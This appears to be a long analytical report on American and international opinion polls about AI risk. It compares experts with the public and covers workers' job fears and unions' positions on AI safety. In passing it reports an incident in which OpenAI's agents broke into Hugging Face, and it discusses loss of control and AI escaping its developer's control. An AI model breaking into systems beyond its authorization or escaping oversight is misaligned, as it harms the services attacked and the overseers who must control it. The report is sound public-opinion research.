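Pollsters who ask about the pace of AI get fairly similar answers. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and about 60% among registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. These results fall within about 11 points of each other, even though the polls used different sampling methods and slightly different wordings.

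Support for a remedy depends heavily on which options people are given. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% of respondents said that companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue probably want something milder.

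Quinnipiac's "stop" would also last only until someone could evaluate the systems. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Its respondents expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and didn't want to give them up.

Few people oppose slowing down AI, but many have no view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and nearly a third didn't take a side. The poll came a week after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of such calls from AI companies.

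### Fear of people using AI, and fear of AI acting alone

Safety specialists often worry most about AI systems that pursue their own goals, while the public worries more about what people will do with AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

The 33% doesn't measure how many Americans worry about AI acting on its own, because people who feared both had to pick one. When CBS asked about the two fears separately, most people said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

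Majorities also express worry about control in response to other questions, although "control" can mean many things. In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. A person could agree with that while thinking of unemployment or fake videos. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In ABC's poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is a worry about dependence.

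Concern about AI safety includes both fears, so how people rank them makes little difference to the overall level of concern, but it does affect which laws they are likely to find convincing.

### Distrust of the companies

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Americans trust the businesses that use AI only slightly more. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly, down from 31%.

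People can distrust AI companies and still think their warnings are sincere. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, about half of the respondents in Politico's poll said AI executives sincerely believed AI could end up destroying humanity. About a quarter (26%) thought the executives said so to make their products look more powerful or important. Someone who believes an executive's warning that his product is dangerous may also trust him less for making it.

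Voters are also split on who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In another Fox poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet Reuters/Ipsos found that most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Americans apparently want the government to act but doubt that it will do so well. That would help explain why Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet *independent* safety standards, even if that slowed development.

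### Who worries more

Democrats worry more than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose the next most serious answer, that there was a significant risk. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

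The partisan gap is wider on issues the parties already fight about. ABC found that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap of 30 points, compared with 16 for extinction. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking. CBS reported that views on AI generally didn't closely follow party or age. In its poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

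Young adults are now among the groups most negative about AI, which was not the case when chatbots were new. In 2023, Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy said the youngest Americans were the exception to the view that AI would be "a vehicle of destruction". In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60.

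Polls differ on which age group is more wary of AI. One Fox poll found voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. But Fox's December 2025 poll found younger voters more in favour of caution. The share of younger voters who were very or extremely worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

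Older people also place more importance on America leading in AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over said this was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Women are more cautious about AI than men. They were more likely to support slower development in Fox's December poll, and in Pew's poll, 36% of women called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 50% of men. In Fox's April 2026 poll, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable opinion of AI, among the highest shares of any group.

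People who use AI worry less about it. Chapman found that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected it to have negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

This might mean that familiarity calms people, but it may equally mean that people who dislike AI avoid it. The figures for young adults count against the first explanation. Fox found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, yet the younger group is the more worried one in most of these polls. Between June and December 2025, monthly use among all voters rose by 6 points to 48%, and 63% were very or extremely worried, a higher share than two years before. If using AI made people much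 less afraid of it, worry should have fallen.

### The trend since 2021, and other countries

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question each time. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found it at 52% again, with 37% equally concerned and excited and 9% more excited than concerned.

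Nearly all of the rise therefore came in 2023. Pew's series can't separate the effect of the chatbots from the effect of the researchers' public warnings that year. Changes since then have been too small to distinguish from chance.

The line is flat partly because of the question, which is about AI in daily life. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become far more worried without changing their answer. The latest survey also ended two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it couldn't measure any reaction to the break-in or to the warnings of September 2026.

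Americans are more worried than people in most other countries surveyed. When Pew asked the question in 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about half, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Britain was in between, closer to the United States. The public was enthusiastic in few of the less worried countries, however, since the most common answer across the 25 was a mixture of concern and excitement.

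Comparisons like this also depend on whom the pollsters can reach. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Japan, for a survey that Google commissioned in autumn 2025. An online survey leaves out few people in Britain but many poorer and more rural people in India, so its Indian average describes people with internet access.

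South Korea's 16% also comes from a question about AI in everyday life. A Korean who enjoys using a chatbot at work may still think a much more powerful system could escape human control. Similarly, half of Americans told ABC that AI was good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society.

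## Experts and the public asked the same questions

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public, yet similar shares of both groups worry that it will spread false information and that the government won't regulate it enough. In these surveys, pollsters asked both groups the same questions. This avoids the differences in wording that make most expert and public polls hard to compare, though it can't correct for who chose to reply.

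### Where the gap is wide and where it nearly vanishes

Pew Research Center ran the largest comparison of this kind. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, broadly defined, between August and October 2024, and published the results in April 2025.

| Answer | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
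| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | 9 |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
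| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The gap is widest on personal benefit. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Even among people who gave a definite answer, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit.

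The mix of men and women doesn't explain the optimism gap either. Men were more hopeful than women in both groups, so an expert sample with many men could exaggerate the gap. But experts were about three times as likely as the public to be hopeful even when compared with people of the same sex. Among men, 63% of experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of the public, and among women the figures were 36% and 12%.

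Answers about jobs changed when people considered particular occupations. About three-quarters of both experts and the public expected fewer cashiers. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more pessimistic about musicians, teachers and doctors.

Only about one in ten experts and one in ten adults thought AI would be good for elections, and few in either group thought it would be good for the news. Pew Research Center reports that about six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

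Experts and the public agree less on some questions than the overall percentages suggest. Almost the same share of experts and the public wanted more control over AI in their own lives, but 26% of the public didn't know what they wanted, compared with 4% of experts. Among those who had a view, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control.

### Later comparisons

Pew's figures are two years old, so they don't reflect how either group reacted to the events of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It found that 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew's figure for experts was similar, but its figure for the public was far lower.

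That doesn't mean Americans warmed to AI. Pew's yearly question about daily life shows no such change, and the institute's public group, though reweighted to resemble the population, consists largely of people who had been especially active in earlier research. People who volunteer to forecast technology may well like it more than others do. The survey also ended two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show the effect of that incident either.

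The two surveys' findings on human relationships seem to conflict. Pew found the public much more concerned than experts about people losing touch with one another, but 68.4% of the institute's experts and 66.7% of its public group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew measured worry while the institute measured belief, so experts may expect this harm as much as the public does but worry about it less, though the samples differ too much to be sure.

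Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public. They recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a site for exchanging surveys. This was a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, most of them European, so its percentages don't describe any wider population.

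Even so, practitioners were again less negative than the public. Among the public, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Over the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect, while 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners expected a positive one. Both groups were more pessimistic than their counterparts in Pew's survey. Across the three surveys, experts were 16 to 39 points more hopeful than the public about the long term, so the direction of the gap is much better established than its size.

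### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Only one of these studies can show how people arrive at an overall view. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom lived in Germany. They recruited the experts through their own networks and email addresses on recent publications, so this sample has weaknesses too.

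Each participant rated 15 short statements, picked at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They used six-point scales to rate how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

On average, experts rated the risk at 19 and the public at 35. Experts rated usefulness at 15, while the public rated it at −5. The overall verdict was slightly negative among experts (−4) and more clearly negative among the public (−20). Even the experts' overall average was below zero, probably because many of the 71 statements describe unpleasant futures.

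Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a method that finds the weights which best predict one rating from others. For the public, they got

overall verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

and for experts

overall verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the first equation predicts that person's verdict will be 3.6 points lower. Between two experts, the same difference in risk ratings would lower the verdict by only 2 points. In both groups, benefit affects the verdict more than risk does, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for experts.

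Brauner and colleagues' conclusion that experts discount risk more heavily than other people do depends on how they group the data. The equations above compare people, and show whether those who see more risk in AI like it less. An appendix compares statements instead, to see whether the riskier ones are judged less favorably. In that comparison, the weights on risk are almost the same, −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public.

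Different weights would explain little of the disagreement anyway. Put the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation:

−3.6 − 0.361 × 19.3 + 0.703 × 15.3 = 0.2

The public's verdict was −20. If people saw the same risks and benefits as experts but still weighed them in their own way, their verdict would rise by 20 points, to slightly above the experts' verdict. About 14 of those points would come from seeing more benefit and 6 from seeing less risk. Germans in this study were therefore more negative than the experts mostly because they expected less benefit from AI.

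### Whether the public and safety specialists fear the same thing

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the average specialist, and safety specialists give much higher estimates of extinction risk than most of their colleagues. None of the published comparisons above reports safety specialists' answers separately, so nobody can check directly whether they agree with the public, but the German ratings of individual statements provide some indirect evidence.

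| Within ten years, AI ... | Likely? Experts | Likely? Public | Good or bad? Experts | Good or bad? Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | −67 | −51 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| creates many jobs | +16 | −31 | +44 | −5 |
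| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |

These scores are positions on a six-option scale, not probabilities. A score of −20 corresponds to the third option, just on the "will not happen" side. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance.

The German public took both extinction and loss of control much more seriously than the academic experts did. On loss of control, the public's average was on the "will happen" side of the scale, while the experts' average was on the other side. In that respect, the public seems closer to safety specialists than to typical AI academics.

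Respondents' ratings of how good or bad each outcome would be are harder to interpret. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative than experts about AI destroying humanity, but the averages in their table show the opposite. The public also rated AI supervision of private life as worse than the destruction of humanity, which hardly anyone can believe. Some respondents may not have taken the extinction statement seriously, and others may have chosen a middling answer because they had no view. Middling answers would also raise the public's likelihood score for anything experts think very unlikely, but they can't explain the public's score for loss of control, which is well above the midpoint of zero.

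Safety specialists usually reason from the expectation that AI will soon become extremely capable, which much of the American public doesn't share. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts gave an average rating of 8.06 and the public 7.25. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability. The median member of the public expected this by 2037.

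The German public was more inclined than the experts to think that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years and that it would be conscious, but much less inclined to think that it would improve people's health. These answers suggest that the public sees AI as powerful but not very useful, whereas safety specialists tend to think it could be both enormously useful and fatal.

Experts and the public both take loss of control seriously, but for most people it is one worry among many, alongside criminals using AI, surveillance and lost jobs. Someone who supports strict limits on AI for those other reasons could lose interest in a law that dealt only with loss of control.

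### Whether people worry because they know too little

Engineers and officials have often assumed that people dislike a new technology because they don't understand it. Critics call this the knowledge-deficit model. If it were right about AI, people who knew more would worry less, and better teaching would close the gap between experts and the public.

Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did, and another in which people with more technical competence trusted it more. But they also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

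About 30% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. With only about 64 people in this group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, but they should have seen a large effect of technical knowledge.

The model also fits safety specialists poorly. They know a great deal about AI and are the most worried group, although many of them may have been worried before they became specialists. Ignorance can also make people too calm. Experts were twice as likely as the public to expect AI to replace truck drivers, perhaps because fewer people outside the field had followed the progress of self-driving vehicles.

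Research on other technologies supports a weak version of the model at best. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science viewed it slightly more favourably. The link was weaker for contested technologies such as genetically modified food.

The sociologist Brian Wynne objected that the model also assumes the experts are right. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists told them that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks. The scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but in the peaty uplands the grass could keep absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted for decades. The farmers had knowledge of their land that the scientists lacked,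 and their later distrust came from this experience.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different account in "Perception of Risk" (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new the danger was and how much people could control it. The ratings fell into two main groups. One, which he called dread, covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other covered hazards that seemed new, invisible and poorly understood.

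The more dread a hazard caused, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings matched expected annual deaths more closely than laypeople's did. Women from a civic organisation and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

If this account applies to AI, the gap between experts and the public should be largest where a machine controls something deadly. In the German study, it often was. The public rated the personal risk of AI flying an aircraft at 37, while experts rated it at −13. For self-driving cars, the ratings were 36 and −11. The gap was small for AI supervision of private life, which the public rated at 67 and experts at 65. This makes sense if people already feel familiar with surveillance.

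But the ranking of risks doesn't fit. Few things could be more dreadful than extinction, yet the public gave it a risk score of only 42, far below surveillance or criminal misuse. Respondents may have scored it lower because they thought it unlikely, but dread is supposed to make people pay less attention to probability. Familiarity is also supposed to reduce worry, but Americans' worry about AI stayed high as chatbots became common.

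Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, criticized Slovic's method. He pointed out that many of the strong correlations came from averaging everyone's ratings of each hazard before comparing hazards, which removes the differences between people. Dread and novelty explained much less of the difference between one person's view and another's. Averaging also made a large difference in the German data. Risk and benefit accounted for 55% of the variation in overall verdicts when Brauner and colleagues compared individual experts, and 92% when they compared averages for each statement.

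Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of expert and lay risk judgements in 2001. They found little good evidence that the two groups judge risk differently, or that experts judge it more accurately. Slovic's well-known risk ranking included only 15 experts. His contrast between a public that responds to dread and experts who follow death rates is also hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because there is no record of annual deaths.

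### Benefits, distrust and the experts' own stake

Low perceived benefit is a better-supported explanation. If people disliked AI mainly because they saw little good in it, the gap between experts and the public should be larger on benefits than on harms, as it was in the German study. Pew's results are also consistent with this explanation. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts but only 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 56% of the public, compared with 21% of practitioners, said AI did no net good in any of the areas listed, which included healthcare and research.

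But cause and effect may run the other way. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Those who read that its benefits were high tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. A general feeling about a technology seems to influence both judgements. A German may call AI useless because they already dislike it, and the regression can't show whether the dislike or the judgement came first.

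Distrust explains less of the gap than one might expect, because both the public and the experts have little faith in AI companies. According to Pew Research Center, the two groups' levels of trust differed by 4 points for companies and 9 for the government. Differences this small can hardly produce a 39-point gap in optimism, unless distrust affects the public's overall view much more strongly than the experts'. This may be the case because experts feel able to judge an AI system for themselves, while other people have to rely on whoever made it. Distrust does help explain why both groups lean towards more regulation.

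Finally, experts may be hopeful because AI is good for them. Their salaries, grants and reputations depend on it, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit personally. In that survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. The same pattern appears when a rule would burden practitioners. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on public data without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin raise the possibility of a conflict of interest.

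Self-interest probably adds to experts' optimism, particularly about companies, but it can't be the only cause. Most superforecasters don't make a living from AI, yet 69.8% of them told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 57.5% of experts. People who were already optimistic about AI were also more likely to choose a career in it.

A personal stake may matter just as much for the public. In Germany, experts and the public both thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, but the experts were neutral about this on average, while the public was clearly against it. The experts also thought AI would create many jobs, which the public doubted. For the statement that AI "threatens my professional future", the public rated the personal risk at 15 and the experts rated it at −13.

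## What workers fear

In August 2026, Gallup found that 27% of American workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). A much larger share of adults, 71%, told Pew that they expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs (WOWO, *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*).

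### Workers and their own jobs

When Gallup first asked employed Americans in 2017 whether they worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, 13% said they did. The share stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021 and had reached 22% by 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. It was 20% in 2025, then rose seven points in a year to 27%. Even if Gallup had surveyed only 500 workers each time, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of more than about five points.

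Workers' worries about layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay hardly changed over the same year, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. Workers were therefore not simply becoming gloomier about the economy.

The fear used to be less common among graduates. In 2021, 8% of college graduates had it, but by 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, 20% did. In 2026 it was 25%, close to the 29% among workers without a degree. The gap is now wider by age than by education. Younger and older workers were about equally worried in 2017 and 2018, but today 34% of those aged 18 to 44 are worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. dpa-AFX mentions signs of weaker hiring for junior positions in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI's overall effect on American employment is still modest.

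More workers worry about losing their job than think they are likely to lose it. In February 2026, 18% told Gallup that technology would probably eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). Only about 3% to 4% have called this "very likely" in most of Gallup's workforce surveys since 2023.

Gallup also found that workers who frequently used AI were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, except where management practices were well structured. Among the general public, people who use AI tend to worry less about it. Both can be true, since an accountant may like a chatbot because it does half her work and also worry that it will do the other half in five years.

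Workers have other worries about AI besides losing their jobs. Many who don't use AI told Gallup that they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or feared for the privacy of their data, according to Linley Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press. In a survey of more than 1,200 workers by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, 95% wanted a human to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026).

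Only 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed using AI to monitor them. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, presented this as a gap between what workers want and what they get, but some of the other 93% may have employers who don't use AI monitoring.

### Why people expect fewer jobs but feel safer about their own

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults from June 2026, described in 劉 (2026), *民調：過半美國人擔憂AI搶走工作*, adds a figure between the personal and the national ones.

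| Question, in short | Who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is your own job likely to go within five years? | Workers, February 2026 | 18% |
| Do you worry that technology will make your job obsolete? | Workers, August 2026 | 27% |
| Do you worry that AI could cost you or your family a livelihood? | Adults, June 2026 | 53% |
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs over 20 years? | Adults, 2026 | 71% |

These answers don't have to conflict. In April 2026 Shuler cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. If those jobs never came back, workers would be right to expect fewer jobs overall, even though about 93% of them could correctly think their own was safe.

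A 60-year-old may expect AI to take over her occupation within 20 years but know she will have retired by then. Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

People also know their own work in detail, including the parts a chatbot does badly, but know most other jobs from the news. In 1984 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook argued from several studies that media reports tend to change people's view of the danger to society more than their view of the danger to themselves. This would fit the CBS News poll, in which workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall, but more of them thought AI would make their own job easier than harder.

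Some of the gap may be wishful thinking. The psychologist Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that students generally rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes, including being fired. But the surveys give little sign that workers as a group underestimate the risk, at least by Goldman's estimate. If "likely" means at least an even chance, the 18% who gave that answer put the average risk across all workers at 9% or more, even if everyone else saw none:

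0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09

That figure is already above Goldman's 7%, and it covers a period half as long. But workers look far too calm if Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, is right that AI will replace half of US white-collar workers.

### Whether fear for jobs leads to fear of losing control

CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. This correlation doesn't show that expecting job losses causes the wider pessimism, since a third belief could produce both. If it does, each layoff blamed on AI would make more people worry about its other dangers, which would help safety campaigners.

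In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half believe AI will soon outdo humans at nearly everything. Of these 50 believers, 40 expect job losses and 30 fear loss of control. Of the 50 sceptics, 20 expect job losses and 10 fear loss of control. Within each half the two fears are unrelated, so a believer who expects job losses is no more likely to fear loss of control than one who doesn't.

In the whole group, however, 28 of the 60 people (47%) who expect job losses also fear loss of control, compared with 12 of the other 40 (30%). The 17-point gap comes entirely from differences in how capable people expect AI to become. Persuading someone that AI will take jobs wouldn't make them fear loss of control unless it also changed their mind about AI's future capabilities.

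Distrust of AI companies, a general dislike of the technology, or a habit of agreeing with pollsters could also lead the same people to report fears about both job losses and loss of control. Causation might also run the other way, with people who already think AI is dangerous finding it easier to believe that it will destroy jobs. A researcher could test whether fear of job losses makes people worry about loss of control by telling a random half of a sample about job losses and then asking everyone about loss of control.

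Fear of losing jobs to AI and fear of losing control of it don't seem to displace each other. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave high importance to human control of AI and about as many to protecting workers, so at least 6 in 10 must have rated both highly, though respondents didn't have to choose between them.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for an article in the Los Angeles Times, worries mainly that AI will take jobs, including his own. He can picture driverless trucks on Interstate 35. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a lesser worry for him, but said he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it.

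### What unions have asked for

Theusch can hold both fears without giving anything up, but a union bargaining over a contract has to decide what it will give up for each clause. So far, unions have mostly used their leverage to bargain over how employers use AI.

The best-known settlements come from Hollywood, where writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118. Under the writers' contract, studios may not count AI output as literary material, because doing so would have let them cut a writer's credit and pay. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. Studios could still use AI, and the writers' contract did not settle whether they could train models on old scripts.

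The AFL-CIO, whose 65 unions represent nearly 15 million workers, has since asked for similar protections in every industry. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the federation says it wants workers to have a say in AI's research and development as well as its use. The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”* lists stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work and copyright protection among the federation's other principles. In her April 2026 speech, Shuler demanded no surveillance in the bathroom, no taking workers' data without consent and no firing "by app".

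In spring 2026 the federation and several of its largest unions signed a letter to Congress, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories warned of discrimination, loss of privacy and economic instability, and wanted minimum federal protections that states could exceed. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, had a narrower complaint. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), which delegates considered in August, said that officials were using AI as an excuse to cut services and jobs and to outsource work.

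Teachers have started to bargain over AI too. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026 (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). The AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently added language on AI to its contract. Its president welcomed tools that make teaching easier, as long as people still make the important decisions.

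In September the AFT announced an agreement with Microsoft on an AI safety standard for schools. Microsoft agreed not to train its models on student or teacher data. Because the agreement was with a supplier, it did not require anything of school districts. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, objects that the agreement excludes general products such as Microsoft's office software and expires after two years.

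### The union that took up catastrophic risk

The AFT is also the clearest case of a large union whose leader has adopted the safety specialists' warning. On 15 September 2026, AFT (2026) used "existential threat" to describe the danger that a collapse in AI investments would pose to the pensions of the union's 1.875 million members. Days later, Weingarten said that warnings that "rogue AI agents could dominate and even extinguish humanity" were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

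In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called on 1 December for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems "that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until independently verified safeguards were in place. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Few safety specialists would ask for more. But she wrote in the first person, and a union president's call is weaker evidence of what teachers think than a members' vote would be.

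Other labor bodies have endorsed similar language without campaigning on it in the same way. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute signed the declaration, but the AFL-CIO itself did not.

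In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), Shuler calls the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", but she was objecting to the lack of protections for people. When she called AI the greatest threat to working people in a lifetime, her examples were surveillance, injuries and lost jobs.

### Whether labor and safety specialists can work together

There are few safety specialists, but unions have members in every state. Shuler told Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that the AFL-CIO would use its local councils to bring members to state legislatures. Safety groups can offer technical knowledge and money in return. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the declaration, planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign. The institute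 also signed the unions' letter to Congress, although the letter was about workplaces.

Both groups want humans to be able to overrule machines, and they want outside oversight of companies they don't trust. Slower development would also give workers more time to retrain and unions more time to negotiate.

But the laws that each side wants most would do little for the other. If a state banned firing by app, a warehouse manager would have to approve each dismissal, but a company elsewhere could still train a model capable of escaping the company's control. If Congress limited the computing power used in training, that company would have to stop, but the warehouse could still time its workers' breaks with the software it already has. Safety research could even make matters worse for workers, because an AI system that reliably follows instructions is a better replacement for an employee than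 one that doesn't.

Unions disagree about data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause their construction until federal safeguards exist. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants backed the bill. Construction unions want the work, and Shuler said no when Mueller asked whether she would support such a moratorium. A strict limit on AI training would probably also reduce demand for new data centers, so it could face the same opposition.

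Money from AI companies is a further reason for doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying $23 million over five years for the AFT's academy, which trains teachers to use AI. The money hasn't kept Weingarten from demanding a pause on the most dangerous systems, which might include her sponsors' systems, but the union has lost little by her demand so far. A limit on AI training that put union members' construction jobs at risk would be a better test of an alliance.

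## Whether expert warnings change people's minds

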